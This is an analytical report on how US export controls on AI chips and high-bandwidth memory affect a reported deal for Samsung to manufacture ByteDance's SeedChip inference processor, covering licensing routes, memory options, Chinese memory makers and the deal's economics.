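Once Samsung packages HBM with a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies, and whether the chip needs a license depends on the processor's classification. BIS reasoned that the controls on finished chips were sufficient. But those controls don't account for memory, so they don't limit how much HBM can be packaged with a slow processor.

In February 2026, Samsung could have put four stacks of HBM3E beside a 5-nanometer SeedChip processor with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 1,600, packaged the chip in South Korea, attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and shipped it to Beijing without a license. To send ByteDance the same four stacks on their own, Samsung would have needed a license, and BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial.

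The terms of the contract could also have mattered. Chip designers sometimes buy HBM themselves and have it delivered to the company that does the packaging. If ByteDance had done this, Samsung would have been supplying loose HBM for a company headquartered in China, even if the delivery stayed within South Korea. The safer arrangement was for Samsung to use its own memory in its own packaging plant and sell ByteDance only the finished chip. TSMC could not have offered this because it makes no HBM.

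The exclusion for packaged HBM applies only if the combined chip's main function is processing. HBM fixed to a logic die that only controls the memory and connects it to other chips still counts as HBM. BIS had reason to worry that companies would abuse the exclusion. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The products looked compliant, but buyers in China could easily remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the practice had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

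A working inference chip would meet the condition, since its purpose is to run models. But a modest processor surrounded by as much HBM as possible resembles what those companies were selling, so Samsung would have wanted evidence that ByteDance was really going to use the chips.

The November rule ended this route for SeedChip without changing the definition of HBM. Samsung now needs a license for the whole package, and the memory would affect how BIS reviews the application. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) explains that the case-by-case policy BIS introduced that January covers chips with total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Five HBM3E stacks at full speed would total 6,270 gigabytes per second, which is under the limit, but six would exceed it.

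### What each kind of memory would do to SeedChip

ByteDance could avoid the HBM control by designing SeedChip for ordinary memory, but the chip would be considerably slower. For the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B, the most tokens per second a single user could receive is the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the 70 gigabytes of weights.

| Memory | Example configuration | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read the weights | Upper limit (tokens per second) |
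|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | Four stacks | 5,016 | 14 ms | 72 |
| GDDR7 | As on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 card | 1,792 | 39 ms | 26 |
| DDR5 | Twelve server modules | 612 | 114 ms | 9 |
| LPDDR5X | As on Apple's M4 Max processor | 546 | 128 ms | 8 |

All four configurations have room for the weights. Flash would hold them easily and is useful for storing models, but it is too slow for running them. A fast drive reads only about 14 gigabytes per second, so each token would take five seconds.

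A small chip could realistically use four HBM stacks. The 30-billion-transistor limit implied a 5-nanometer die of about 231 square millimeters, and a die of that area measuring 22 by 10.5 millimeters would have room for two stacks along each long side.

A chatbot that produces 26 tokens a second writes faster than most people read, so GDDR7 looks adequate for one user. Serving many users at once is a harder test. A chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, which either four HBM3E stacks or GDDR7 could provide, has 26 gigabytes left after loading the weights. A conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs a 1.3-gigabyte cache, so the chip can hold 20 of them at once.

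To give each of those users one more token, the chip reads all 96 gigabytes. With GDDR7 this takes 54 milliseconds, so each user gets about 19 tokens a second and the chip produces about 370 in total. HBM3E cuts the time to 19 milliseconds, which allows 52 tokens a second per user and about 1,050 in total. The arithmetic for 20 users takes 14 milliseconds on a processor just under the 1,600 limit, so memory is the bottleneck in both cases.

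ByteDance would therefore need nearly three processors with GDDR7 to do the work of one with HBM3E. That might still be reasonable for a company that can't get HBM. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board, so they don't need the silicon interposer that connects HBM to a processor, and ByteDance could buy them from Samsung separately. Nvidia also used GDDR memory in the RTX6000D, its 2025 chip for China.

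LPDDR5X is a poor substitute in this example because each user would wait an eighth of a second or more for every token. It would suit smaller models better, since a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights could run at up to 78 tokens a second.

### Samsung's HBM sales to China

Before the control, China was a large market for Samsung's HBM. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2024 that about 30% of the company's HBM revenue in the first half of that year had come from Chinese customers.

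Chinese companies then bought as much as they could. Grunewald and Akula estimate that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung over the nine months in which Washington was signaling that controls were coming. BIS announced the rule on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until December 31 to comply with most of it. That month, Huawei and other Chinese buyers reportedly bought another 7 million stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion.

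SeedChip's memory needs look small beside these figures. With four stacks on each chip, the 100,000 units planned for 2026 would use 400,000 stacks, about 6% of what Chinese companies reportedly bought from Samsung in that month. Even 350,000 units would use only 1.4 million stacks.

Samsung's HBM sales to China since then are harder to measure, because the company does not publish HBM sales by country. When it reported results for the first quarter of 2025, it said HBM sales had fallen, partly because of export controls on AI chips. That effect can't be attributed to the HBM control alone, since Samsung also loses a sale when Nvidia or AMD can't ship a processor containing its memory. Direct sales of loose HBM to Chinese companies should have nearly stopped, given the presumption of denial.

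Demand for the memory persists. Two people told Reuters that Chinese companies have looked for it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to a report summarized by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Samsung has plenty of other customers. It had 33% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK Hynix with 50% and ahead of the American company Micron with 18%.

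### How far Chinese makers have come

If ByteDance could buy good HBM in China, Samsung's would matter less. The most advanced Chinese effort is at CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

The problem is yield, the share of output that meets specifications. Popa's sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives separate yields of 30% for making the memory dies and 70% for the later steps. If both figures are right, the overall yield would be 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, which fits the lower end of the range, and CXMT would lose more of its output making the dies than stacking them.

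One source said that in tests, CXMT's working HBM3E stacks were slower than their name suggests, performing more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. They will probably also cost more than comparable foreign memory. CXMT has nevertheless sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and in late October expected limited production to begin within two months. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to go ahead to China's memory shortage. A manufacturer with easier access to foreign equipment, or one whose customers had other suppliers, would have had more reason to improve its yield first.

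Chinese companies have been slower to produce HBM than some analysts expected. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula estimated that they could make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100. The figures fit only if "dies" means finished stacks: 7 million divided by eight stacks per processor, with 70% of the packaged processors working, gives about 610,000. Grunewald and Akula called the estimate highly uncertain, and it now looks too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume at the end of November.

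Huawei is a partial exception. Downing reports that it ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Huawei competes with ByteDance's chip project and needs the memory for its Ascend processors, so it is an unlikely supplier for SeedChip.

ByteDance could conceivably send CXMT's stacks to South Korea for Samsung to package with SeedChip. That would not avoid the US control, which also covers HBM made in China with qualifying American tools. Grunewald and Akula note that CXMT relies on equipment from the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research. Sending the stacks to South Korea for ByteDance would therefore need a license, and so would delivering the finished chip. With a processor made in China, ByteDance could use Chinese HBM without involving Samsung, though it would have to compete for a very small supply. The license requirement also applies to transfers within China,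 but BIS would find it hard to enforce between two Chinese companies.

### The shortage of ordinary memory

Ordinary memory has also become scarce, largely because of AI. Memory makers have moved production from standard DRAM to HBM, and Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025. The shortage was therefore already severe when Reuters reported the Samsung talks in February 2026.

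It has continued since. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026, the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese AI chip companies raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, according to the Reuters reporting that Popa summarizes.

A buyer without a long-term agreement has to compete for the supply left over by buyers who have one. ByteDance therefore has good reason to negotiate for DDR5 or flash even if Samsung can't sell it any HBM, because AI servers need large amounts of both. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 processors, has 640 gigabytes of HBM, 2,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory and about 30,000 gigabytes of flash. If ByteDance installed 100,000 SeedChips in servers built to the same proportions, it would need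 12,500 servers with 25 million gigabytes of ordinary memory. Inference servers can run with less ordinary memory than this, but they still need some.

ByteDance's Nvidia servers and the ordinary servers behind TikTok and Douyin need this memory too, so a supply agreement would be useful whatever happened to SeedChip. The agreement could reserve a quantity for several years or limit price increases, and ByteDance could offer a foundry order in return. This would explain why one of Reuters' sources thought the shortage made the deal attractive, even if the companies were not discussing HBM.

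CXMT is a much stronger alternative source of ordinary memory than of HBM. Popa reports that it has 10% of global DRAM revenue. But Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that its profits have risen sharply and it has gained more power over prices, so ByteDance can't expect a bargain. An agreement with Samsung would give ByteDance a second large supplier and a stronger position in negotiations with CXMT.

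US law places few restrictions on such an agreement. 3A090 does not cover DDR, LPDDR, GDDR or flash, so the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing does not apply to these chips when they are made in Korea. Samsung already makes flash at a plant in Xi'an, China.

Samsung would still have to check how ByteDance planned to use the memory, because the separate rule for supercomputers, in the text published by BIS, could apply even to ordinary memory if Samsung knew it was going into a supercomputer in China. BIS could also restrict sales by letter or by putting ByteDance on the Entity List. Otherwise, Samsung could sign a contract for ordinary memory now, with or without an order for SeedChip.

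## The two ways left: an approved designer or a license

Samsung can still sell ByteDance ordinary memory, but it can no longer clear SeedChip for shipment based on its transistor count. As Lee reported, the only route left without a license is to use a designer that BIS has approved or authorized. With an approved partner, a SeedChip about as fast as Nvidia's H20 could be possible, provided the partner really designed it. A license is much less likely, because BIS wrote its more lenient January 2026 policy for chips already sold in the United States.

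### ByteDance's partners

BIS's list of approved designers includes three companies that have reportedly worked or negotiated with ByteDance on custom chips: Broadcom, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. The reports concern several different products:

| Partner | Product | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 7-nanometer AI processor | In supply to ByteDance by June 2024 |
| Broadcom | 5-nanometer AI processor | Under discussion in June 2024, with no deal reached |
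| Qualcomm | Custom chips, which one source called video processing units | In talks in June 2026, with nothing signed |
| Qualcomm | ByteDance's next-generation CPU | Collaboration reported in June 2026 |
| MediaTek | Custom AI chips for data centers | Close to a deal in October 2026 |

Broadcom has worked with ByteDance since at least 2022, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance collaborates with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip* (2024). Fortune described most of that business as server and networking equipment. The 5-nanometer processor was supposed to lower ByteDance's procurement costs and secure its supply of advanced chips. It had not reached production by September 2025.

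The Qualcomm reports are easier to misread as being about chips that run chatbots. *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters story based on four people. Qualcomm would design the chips partly with technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections that Qualcomm had bought for about $2.4 billion. One source mentioned video processing units, due for mass production by the end of 2026. Such chips compress and convert video, which TikTok has to do on a huge scale, but they do not run a chatbot. *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (RYT9, 2026), a Thai summary of the same story, adds that ByteDance might also be considering other partners.

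Five days later, Chen reported that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm to speed up development and help secure foundry capacity. That report was about the CPU, so it is not evidence that Qualcomm had found a factory for SeedChip.

The foundry presumption also applies to the CPU, because it covers every advanced logic chip. A CPU usually does much less of the arithmetic that total processing performance (TPP) measures than an AI processor does, so Qualcomm could probably attest to a CPU's performance more comfortably.

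MediaTek is the most recent candidate. *ByteDance Nears MediaTek ASIC Deal* (Prior, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was close to signing with the company for custom AI chips. All these talks began before the November 2026 rule, so they were not a response to it. But the rule has made an approved partner more valuable, because such a partner can now offer legal access to a foundry as well as engineering help.

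### What an approved designer can attest

Samsung can rely on an approved designer's figures for a chip's TPP and performance density, so it does not have to count transistors. This route also has no condition about who packages the chip.

That would raise the TPP limit for a 5-nanometer SeedChip from 1,600 under the old packaging routes to 2,400, provided the die is at least 750 square millimeters. The H20's TPP is about 2,400 too. Samsung could also package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the SeedChip.

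The designer's statement does not change the chip's classification, however. Suppose Broadcom had designed three versions of SeedChip and reported their figures accurately:

| TPP and die area | Performance density | Class | What Samsung would need for delivery to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 on 800 mm² | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 | No license |
| 2,300 on 700 mm² | 3.3 | 3A090.b | License Exception NAC or a license |
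| 4,000 on 600 mm² | 6.7 | 3A090.a | A license |

The first two chips are equally fast, but the smaller one is denser and falls under 3A090.b. Broadcom's statement would remove the presumption for both, since neither falls under 3A090.a. Samsung would still have to use NAC or get a license for the smaller one.

If BIS did not object, NAC could also permit a faster 5-nanometer chip, with a TPP just under 4,800 on a single die larger than 811 square millimeters.

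A designer has good reasons to report accurately. The Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend or revoke approved status, and companies that apply for it must keep records and accept on-site reviews by US officials. Qualcomm sells phone processors to Chinese manufacturers, and losing its status would complicate that much larger business.

### Who counts as the designer

The approved designer route depends on the term "designer," which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define when it issued the foundry rule. BIS did add five other definitions to the EAR, including one for "front-end fabricator."

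Custom chips often have more than one designer. The customer may decide what the chip should do and write the code that describes its circuits, while a company such as Broadcom turns the code into a physical layout. Google develops its AI processors with Broadcom in roughly this way. BIS has approved both Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, so nobody has to decide which of them is the designer. BIS has also approved Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which have custom chips too.

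Broadcom would clearly be the designer if ByteDance specified only the speed, memory and power consumption it wanted and Broadcom did the rest. ByteDance would be the designer if it finished the design and Qualcomm only placed the order with Samsung. Bloomberg's May 2026 account of the Qualcomm deal described Qualcomm turning a finished ByteDance design into a product ready for manufacture, which is close to the second arrangement.

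The difficult case is a chip for which ByteDance writes the circuit code and Qualcomm produces the layout. BIS's reasons for the foundry rule offer some guidance. It said that companies cannot attest to the performance of chips they have not designed, assembled, tested or packaged themselves. It also wanted to stop foundries from relying on the end user's word, which they would still be doing if Qualcomm simply repeated ByteDance's figures.

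But a company that lays out a chip knows how many multiplication units it has, how fast they are meant to run and how large the die is. It could calculate both TPP and performance density from its own knowledge, which is what BIS wants from a trusted designer.

The purpose of the November rule favors a stricter reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. If hiring an approved company for the final steps were enough, ByteDance could regain access to Samsung's factory without BIS reviewing the chip.

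The stricter reading seems safer for SeedChip, which Reuters' sources described as ByteDance's own development. Samsung could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before relying on a partner's statement. Selling the chips to Qualcomm for resale would not avoid the headquarters test.

ByteDance could also hire an authorized designer, such as a smaller design company in South Korea or Taiwan, but this option will soon narrow. Under BIS's April extension, a designer that applies for approval on the last day, December 31, 2026, keeps its temporary status only until June 29, 2027. A new design would be unlikely to reach production by then, so the designer would need full approval.

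Moving SeedChip to a partner's design could save ByteDance's project, but Samsung might still lose the order. The partner would have a say in choosing the foundry, and ByteDance's 2024 plan with Broadcom relied on TSMC.

### The review policy of January 2026

If no approved designer can vouch for SeedChip, Samsung has to apply for a license. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send 3A090.a chips to China with a presumption of denial. A rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of these applications.

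The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second.

SeedChip would almost certainly be slow enough, but an applicant also has to meet conditions about where the chip ships from, who else buys it and how the customer will use it.

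| Condition | Would SeedChip meet it? |
|---|---|
| TPP and memory bandwidth below the limits | Almost certainly |
| Export from the United States to an end user in China or Macau | No, if Samsung ships from South Korea |
| Commercially available in the United States on January 15, 2026 | No |
| Total sent to China and Macau at most half of the total sold in the United States | No |
| No delay to orders from American customers | Difficult for Samsung to certify |
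| No diversion of foundry capacity from American users | Possibly |
| No military use or prohibited users, with screening of remote customers | Possibly |
| Adequate physical security at the receiving site | Probably |
| Testing by an independent laboratory in the United States | Only if the chips pass through the United States |

### Where SeedChip fails

The shipping route alone disqualifies a normal Samsung delivery from case-by-case review. The Federal Register notice limits that review to exports from the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for "exports from abroad," such as a shipment from South Korea to China.

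Samsung could try to fix this by sending finished chips to the United States and having a company there export them to China. That would also make the laboratory test possible, but it would not satisfy the two conditions about American sales.

In the rule's summary, BIS said eligible chips had to be commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. ByteDance did not expect its first SeedChip samples until the end of March and was developing the chip for its own use. BIS did not repeat the date in the regulation itself, so a lawyer could argue that later chips also qualify.

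That argument would not help SeedChip, because the regulation also ties exports to American sales. The total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers for use in the United States. Every chip of a given model has the same TPP, so this limits exports to half the number of units shipped for American use. To send China the 100,000 SeedChips planned for 2026, the seller would first have to ship 200,000 to American customers, and with no American customers it could send none.

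An approved partner would face the same limit if it designed a custom chip above the 3A090 thresholds for ByteDance. A standard chip that Qualcomm also sold widely in the United States would have a better chance, but it would no longer be a ByteDance design, and the January 15 date would still be an obstacle.

### The remaining certifications

BIS probably had Nvidia in mind more than Samsung when it wrote the supply condition. An applicant must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders for any of its "advanced-node integrated circuits." Elsewhere in the EAR, BIS defines that term to include advanced DRAM and flash memory with at least 128 layers, as well as logic chips. If the same definition applies here and Samsung is the applicant, it would have to certify that making SeedChip would not delay American orders for its memory. That would be hard to promise during a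 severe memory shortage, especially if SeedChip uses HBM.

The applicant must also certify that the order will not take foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, away from chips of a similar or newer generation made for American users. Samsung could make a reasonable case if it had idle production lines. A standard wafer holds about 260 dies of 231 square millimeters, so 100,000 small SeedChips would need about 380 wafers before allowing for defects. A version with a 750-square-millimeter die would need about 1,400. Either is a small order for an advanced factory, although BIS might be less willing to accept a later expansion to 350,000 chips.

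The conditions on use would require ByteDance to disclose a lot about its data centers. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that companies on the Entity List will not get remote access. It must describe the site's physical security and explain how ByteDance screens its customers. If ByteDance rents out computing power on SeedChips, the applicant must also list the intended users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

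ByteDance could meet these conditions more easily if it kept the chips for Doubao and its other services. A further restriction on transferring the weights of models trained on the chips would hardly matter, because SeedChip is reportedly meant to run models that ByteDance has trained on other hardware.

Testing is demanding but feasible for a chip that is already in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there, have no financial stake in the sale and be free of Chinese control. Before each shipment, the laboratory checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, and may test a representative sample from the batch. ByteDance would have to let an American laboratory examine a processor whose existence it has not publicly confirmed.

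### The standard that applies instead

Because SeedChip does not qualify for case-by-case review, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, whether the chips were going to China or to ByteDance elsewhere. Oddly, an H200 shipped from the United States can get case-by-case review if it is going to ByteDance in Beijing but faces a presumption of denial if it is going to ByteDance in Singapore.

ByteDance might also invoke Section 744.23, which provides for case-by-case review where a foreign product outside its license requirements performs the same function. ByteDance could cite Huawei's Ascend processors as an alternative to SeedChip. But BIS has warned that using certain Ascend chips may itself violate US controls, so they are a poor example of a product outside those controls. The January rule also provides that its own review policy takes precedence when an application meets the criteria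 of more than one policy.

BIS mentions no change to the January policy in its summary of the November rule. The rule created a separate license requirement for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. ByteDance could therefore face a more favorable standard for renting time on powerful American chips abroad than for buying a modest chip of its own from Samsung.

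### How BIS has handled licenses since January

BIS expected the January policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a realistic chance of approval. The agency's decisions are hard to track because US law generally keeps license applications confidential. The public usually learns about decisions from the companies, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

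ByteDance's H200 purchases are a poor guide to SeedChip's chances of getting a license, because BIS wrote the January policy with the H200 in mind. Samsung and TSMC's reported suspension of shipments after the November rule is more relevant, because it suggests that the foundries did not already have licenses for those orders. Some other Chinese-designed chips may have had licenses, but the available reporting does not establish that.

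### Whether BIS should grant one

ByteDance's best argument is that a SeedChip with a TPP just below 1,600 would have about a tenth of the H200's computing power. If BIS is willing to consider allowing H200 exports to China, it is hard to justify refusing SeedChip on the ground that the chip itself is too powerful.

A license would also give Washington some control, because BIS could limit the number of chips, require tests and restrict where ByteDance used them. If ByteDance took the design to a Chinese foundry instead, BIS would have much less information and little practical ability to enforce conditions. That foundry would gain revenue and experience that would otherwise go to a company in an allied country.

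ByteDance could add that some of its work worries the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) less than chatbots do. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, from the November restriction on data centers because these systems "do not pose the same national security threat." The exemption does not cover the sale of a SeedChip to ByteDance, but a license could limit the chips to recommending videos. That condition would make the license much less useful if ByteDance wants the chips for Doubao.

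Considering the whole project strengthens the case against a license. A hundred thousand SeedChips, each with a TPP of almost 1,600, would have a combined TPP of about 160 million. Morrison Foerster reports that the new data center control starts at 12 million, so the planned order would be more than 13 times the amount BIS treats as significant. SeedChips would also add to whatever ByteDance could buy from Nvidia, and they wouldn't be subject to the limit that ties H200 exports to American sales.

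Selling China a chip also differs from manufacturing one that a Chinese company has designed. When ByteDance buys an H200, it still depends on Nvidia's designs and software. With SeedChip, its engineers would learn from each production run and could use that knowledge in a later chip made in China. They would have to redo the physical layout for a Chinese factory, but much of the architecture and software could carry over. BIS gave US leadership in AI as a reason for the January policy, and helping a Chinese competitor to Nvidia would not obviously serve that aim.

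The difficulty of verification is a weaker objection. BIS has good reason to distrust a Chinese designer's figures after the Sophgo case, but it could require Samsung to package the chips and an independent laboratory to test them. These requirements would guard against false performance claims but would not limit the experience ByteDance gained or the total computing power it acquired.

Those last two concerns make a license for mass production unlikely. Samsung would have a better argument for a few hundred test chips, which would add very little computing power. But the presumption of denial would still apply, and the samples would help ByteDance improve its design. The timing is also poor. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS issued the November rule amid predictions of intense congressional scrutiny, and officials would have to explain to Congress why they were giving a Chinese designer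 access to a factory in an allied country so soon after restricting that access.

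## What the deal is worth to Samsung and to ByteDance

Samsung would lose little revenue if it never made SeedChip. Even at the largest reported volume, the order would probably earn its foundry less than $320 million, about a tenth of the foundry's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. ByteDance has more at stake because it would have to replace the chips with expensive ones from Nvidia, Chinese processors that are in short supply, or rented computing abroad, which BIS restricted in the November 2026 rule.

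### How many wafers the order needs

Reuters' sources gave targets of 100,000 chips in 2026 and eventually 350,000, but SeedChip's die area is unknown. Two 5-nanometer designs suggest a plausible range of 231 to about 750 square millimeters. The smaller die would hold about 30 billion transistors, the old limit for a Chinese designer. ByteDance would need the larger one to approach an H20's computing power while staying outside entry 3A090.

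A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 260 of the small dies or 70 of the large ones, and some of them will be faulty. Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, which relays a Korea Herald report, gives roughly 70% as the yield a foundry often needs for mass production to be profitable. The large die has 750 ÷ 231, or about 3.25, times the area of the small one, so it has 3.25 times the exposure to random defects. If 70% of the small dies work, the share of large ones that work will be 0.70 to the power of 3.25, or about 31%.

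Foundries keep their wafer prices private. The revenue column below assumes $10,000 to $20,000 per wafer, a deliberately wide range for a 5-nanometer process.

| Die area (mm²) | Chips | Wafers | Foundry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 100,000 | 550 | $5.5 million to $11 million |
| 231 | 350,000 | 1,900 | $19 million to $38 million |
| 750 | 100,000 | 4,550 | $46 million to $91 million |
| 750 | 350,000 | 15,900 | $159 million to $318 million |

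The figures for the large die are probably too high, because designers of big AI chips include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. On the other hand, the table leaves out packaging and the one-time charge for masks.

Samsung's foundry had revenue of $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). A first order of 100,000 small chips would add less than half a percent to that quarter's revenue. Samsung's AI chip contract with Tesla is worth about $16.5 billion over eight years, or an average of $2.1 billion a year. The largest SeedChip order in the table would equal about 15% of that yearly average.

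Samsung could earn more from the memory. Chinese companies' reported purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung in December 2024 imply a price of at least $143 per stack. At that price, four stacks for each of 100,000 SeedChips would bring in $57 million, more than five times the revenue from the small dies. Newer memory would cost more, especially during a shortage. But Samsung doesn't need ByteDance as a customer to sell HBM.

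### Whether Samsung's foundry needs the work

Samsung's foundry seemed likely to welcome any customer when Reuters reported the talks in February 2026. It lost money for five straight quarters through the first quarter of that year, though Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, thought in June that it could return to profit in the second half.

Samsung's foundry and its chip design business, System LSI, together lost an estimated 1.5 trillion won or so in the third quarter, according to Ko (2026) in *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*. Samsung does not publish separate profits for the two, so the foundry alone may have done better or worse than the combined figure. Ko put the memory business's profit at around 110 trillion won.

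Revenue is just as lopsided. According to Park's *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (2026), memory accounted for 140.7 trillion of the chip division's 147.1 trillion won that quarter. Everything else the division sells brought in 6.4 trillion won, or about 4%.

Samsung's advanced lines are busy despite the losses. Samsung told investors that these lines had reached maximum use in the first quarter of 2026, when it was reportedly talking to ByteDance. In October, it again reported higher utilization and strong demand for advanced processes, according to 东方财富网's *三星电子：晶圆代工业务产能利用率提升、先进制程需求旺盛* (2026). Part of the loss comes from its $37 billion factory in Taylor, Texas, which was running up construction and depreciation costs before it had much output.

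When the lines are full, a new order helps only if it pays better than the work it displaces. Samsung has also been able to raise its prices at 5 nanometers and below. Its customers and prospects in 2026 included much larger companies in AI hardware than ByteDance's chip unit. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, named Google among the companies that had placed orders or were negotiating. Others appear in the Korea Herald's account:

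| Company | Product | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Groq LP30 AI accelerator | In production |
| Nvidia | Drive AGX Thor, for self-driving cars | In production, with Samsung involved |
| Tesla | AI chips | Eight-year contract |
| AMD | Part of its next generation of graphics processors | Under consideration |
| BYD | Car chips at 2 and 4 nanometers | In talks |

Samsung's memory division also needs the foundry. Each stack of Samsung's HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, sits on a base die that the foundry makes on its 4-nanometer process. HBM4 sales more than tripled between the second and third quarters, as Ko reported, and reached 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue. A 4-nanometer SeedChip would have competed with these base dies and Nvidia's Groq chips for the same production line.

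Samsung is unlikely to add much foundry capacity. DIGITIMES's *三星11萬片晶圓代工預定產能轉往DRAM 先進製程產能集中台積電態勢加劇* (2026) reports that Samsung has reassigned planned foundry capacity of about 110,000 wafers a month to DRAM. The Taylor factory will be the only new foundry capacity it adds through 2030. The largest SeedChip order, 15,900 wafers, equals a little over four days of the reassigned capacity.

That makes it less likely that ByteDance could win scarce memory by offering a foundry order. In early 2026 Samsung might have valued ByteDance as a well-known customer with several other chips in development. But a few million dollars of wafer revenue is little incentive for a company that can sell all the memory it makes.

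### Samsung's Chinese foundry customers

ByteDance would not have been the first Chinese internet company to have Samsung make an AI chip. In December 2019, Samsung and Baidu announced that Samsung would manufacture Baidu's Kunlun processor on its 14-nanometer process early the next year and package it with HBM2 memory, using an interposer. They said the chip could perform up to 260 trillion operations per second, with memory bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second. SeedChip would have been a similar arrangement, with Samsung supplying fabrication, packaging and perhaps memory. Baidu placed its order nearly three years before BIS first controlled AI chips.

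Samsung's more recent Chinese business is in car chips. Nio, an electric car maker, uses Samsung's 5-nanometer process for a self-driving chip that it says contains more than 50 billion transistors. That is too many for the packaging routes that BIS closed in November, so Samsung would have needed a license to keep shipping the chip after January 2025, unless an approved designer was responsible for it. It isn't publicly clear which permission Samsung used.

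An order from BYD, which sells far more cars than Nio, could be worth more to Samsung than SeedChip. The foundry presumption covers even BYD's car chips, so BYD would need to partner with an approved or authorized designer, or Samsung would need a license. The November rule probably matters to Samsung more because of customers like BYD than because of ByteDance.

### What Samsung would risk

A fine for an unlicensed SeedChip sale might not be very large. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction, which would be $11 million to about $640 million for the orders in the table, not counting memory. TSMC's possible $1 billion penalty reflects a much larger volume of dies.

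Samsung has more to lose from a worse relationship with BIS, because it needs the agency's permission to equip its flash memory plant in Xi'an, China. For years Samsung had "validated end-user" status, which let it bring American chipmaking tools to its Chinese factories without applying for individual licenses. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw that status at the end of the year. Reuters reported on December 30, 2025, that Washington had instead approved an annual license for 2026.

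Samsung was negotiating with ByteDance about six weeks after receiving a license for its Xi'an plant that it would have to seek again for 2027. If BIS refused, Samsung could keep running the plant for a while, but it would struggle to upgrade the equipment and eventually to replace it. Nobody has reported that BIS connected the license to SeedChip or any other foundry order, but Samsung's lawyers could consider the connection even if BIS never made it explicit.

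The US government has its own reasons not to punish Samsung severely. American companies are short of memory, and Samsung is one of only three large suppliers of HBM, so a punishment that disrupted its production would hurt them too. But Samsung would have little reason to take that risk for an order worth less than half a percent of its foundry's quarterly revenue.

### What the chips would save ByteDance

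SeedChip's value to ByteDance can be estimated from the price of the processors it would otherwise buy. If each SeedChip had a total processing performance (TPP) just under 1,600, the old license-free limit for a 5-nanometer chip, 350,000 of them would match the computing power of about 236,000 H20s. At roughly $12,000 each, near the low end of the prices reported in 2024, that many H20s would cost $2.8 billion. The planned 100,000 SeedChips would replace about $800 million worth of H20s.

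The cost of designing and making the chips would reduce ByteDance's savings. The wafers would be a minor expense, while memory, packaging and circuit boards would cost much more. Designing a 5-nanometer processor and writing its software can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The savings could therefore be small at 100,000 units and substantial at 350,000, which may be why ByteDance wanted to raise production.

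Nvidia's H200 is a much stronger alternative. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. The report did not give a figure for each company, and permission from Beijing did not guarantee delivery. If ByteDance took a third, it would have about 133,000.

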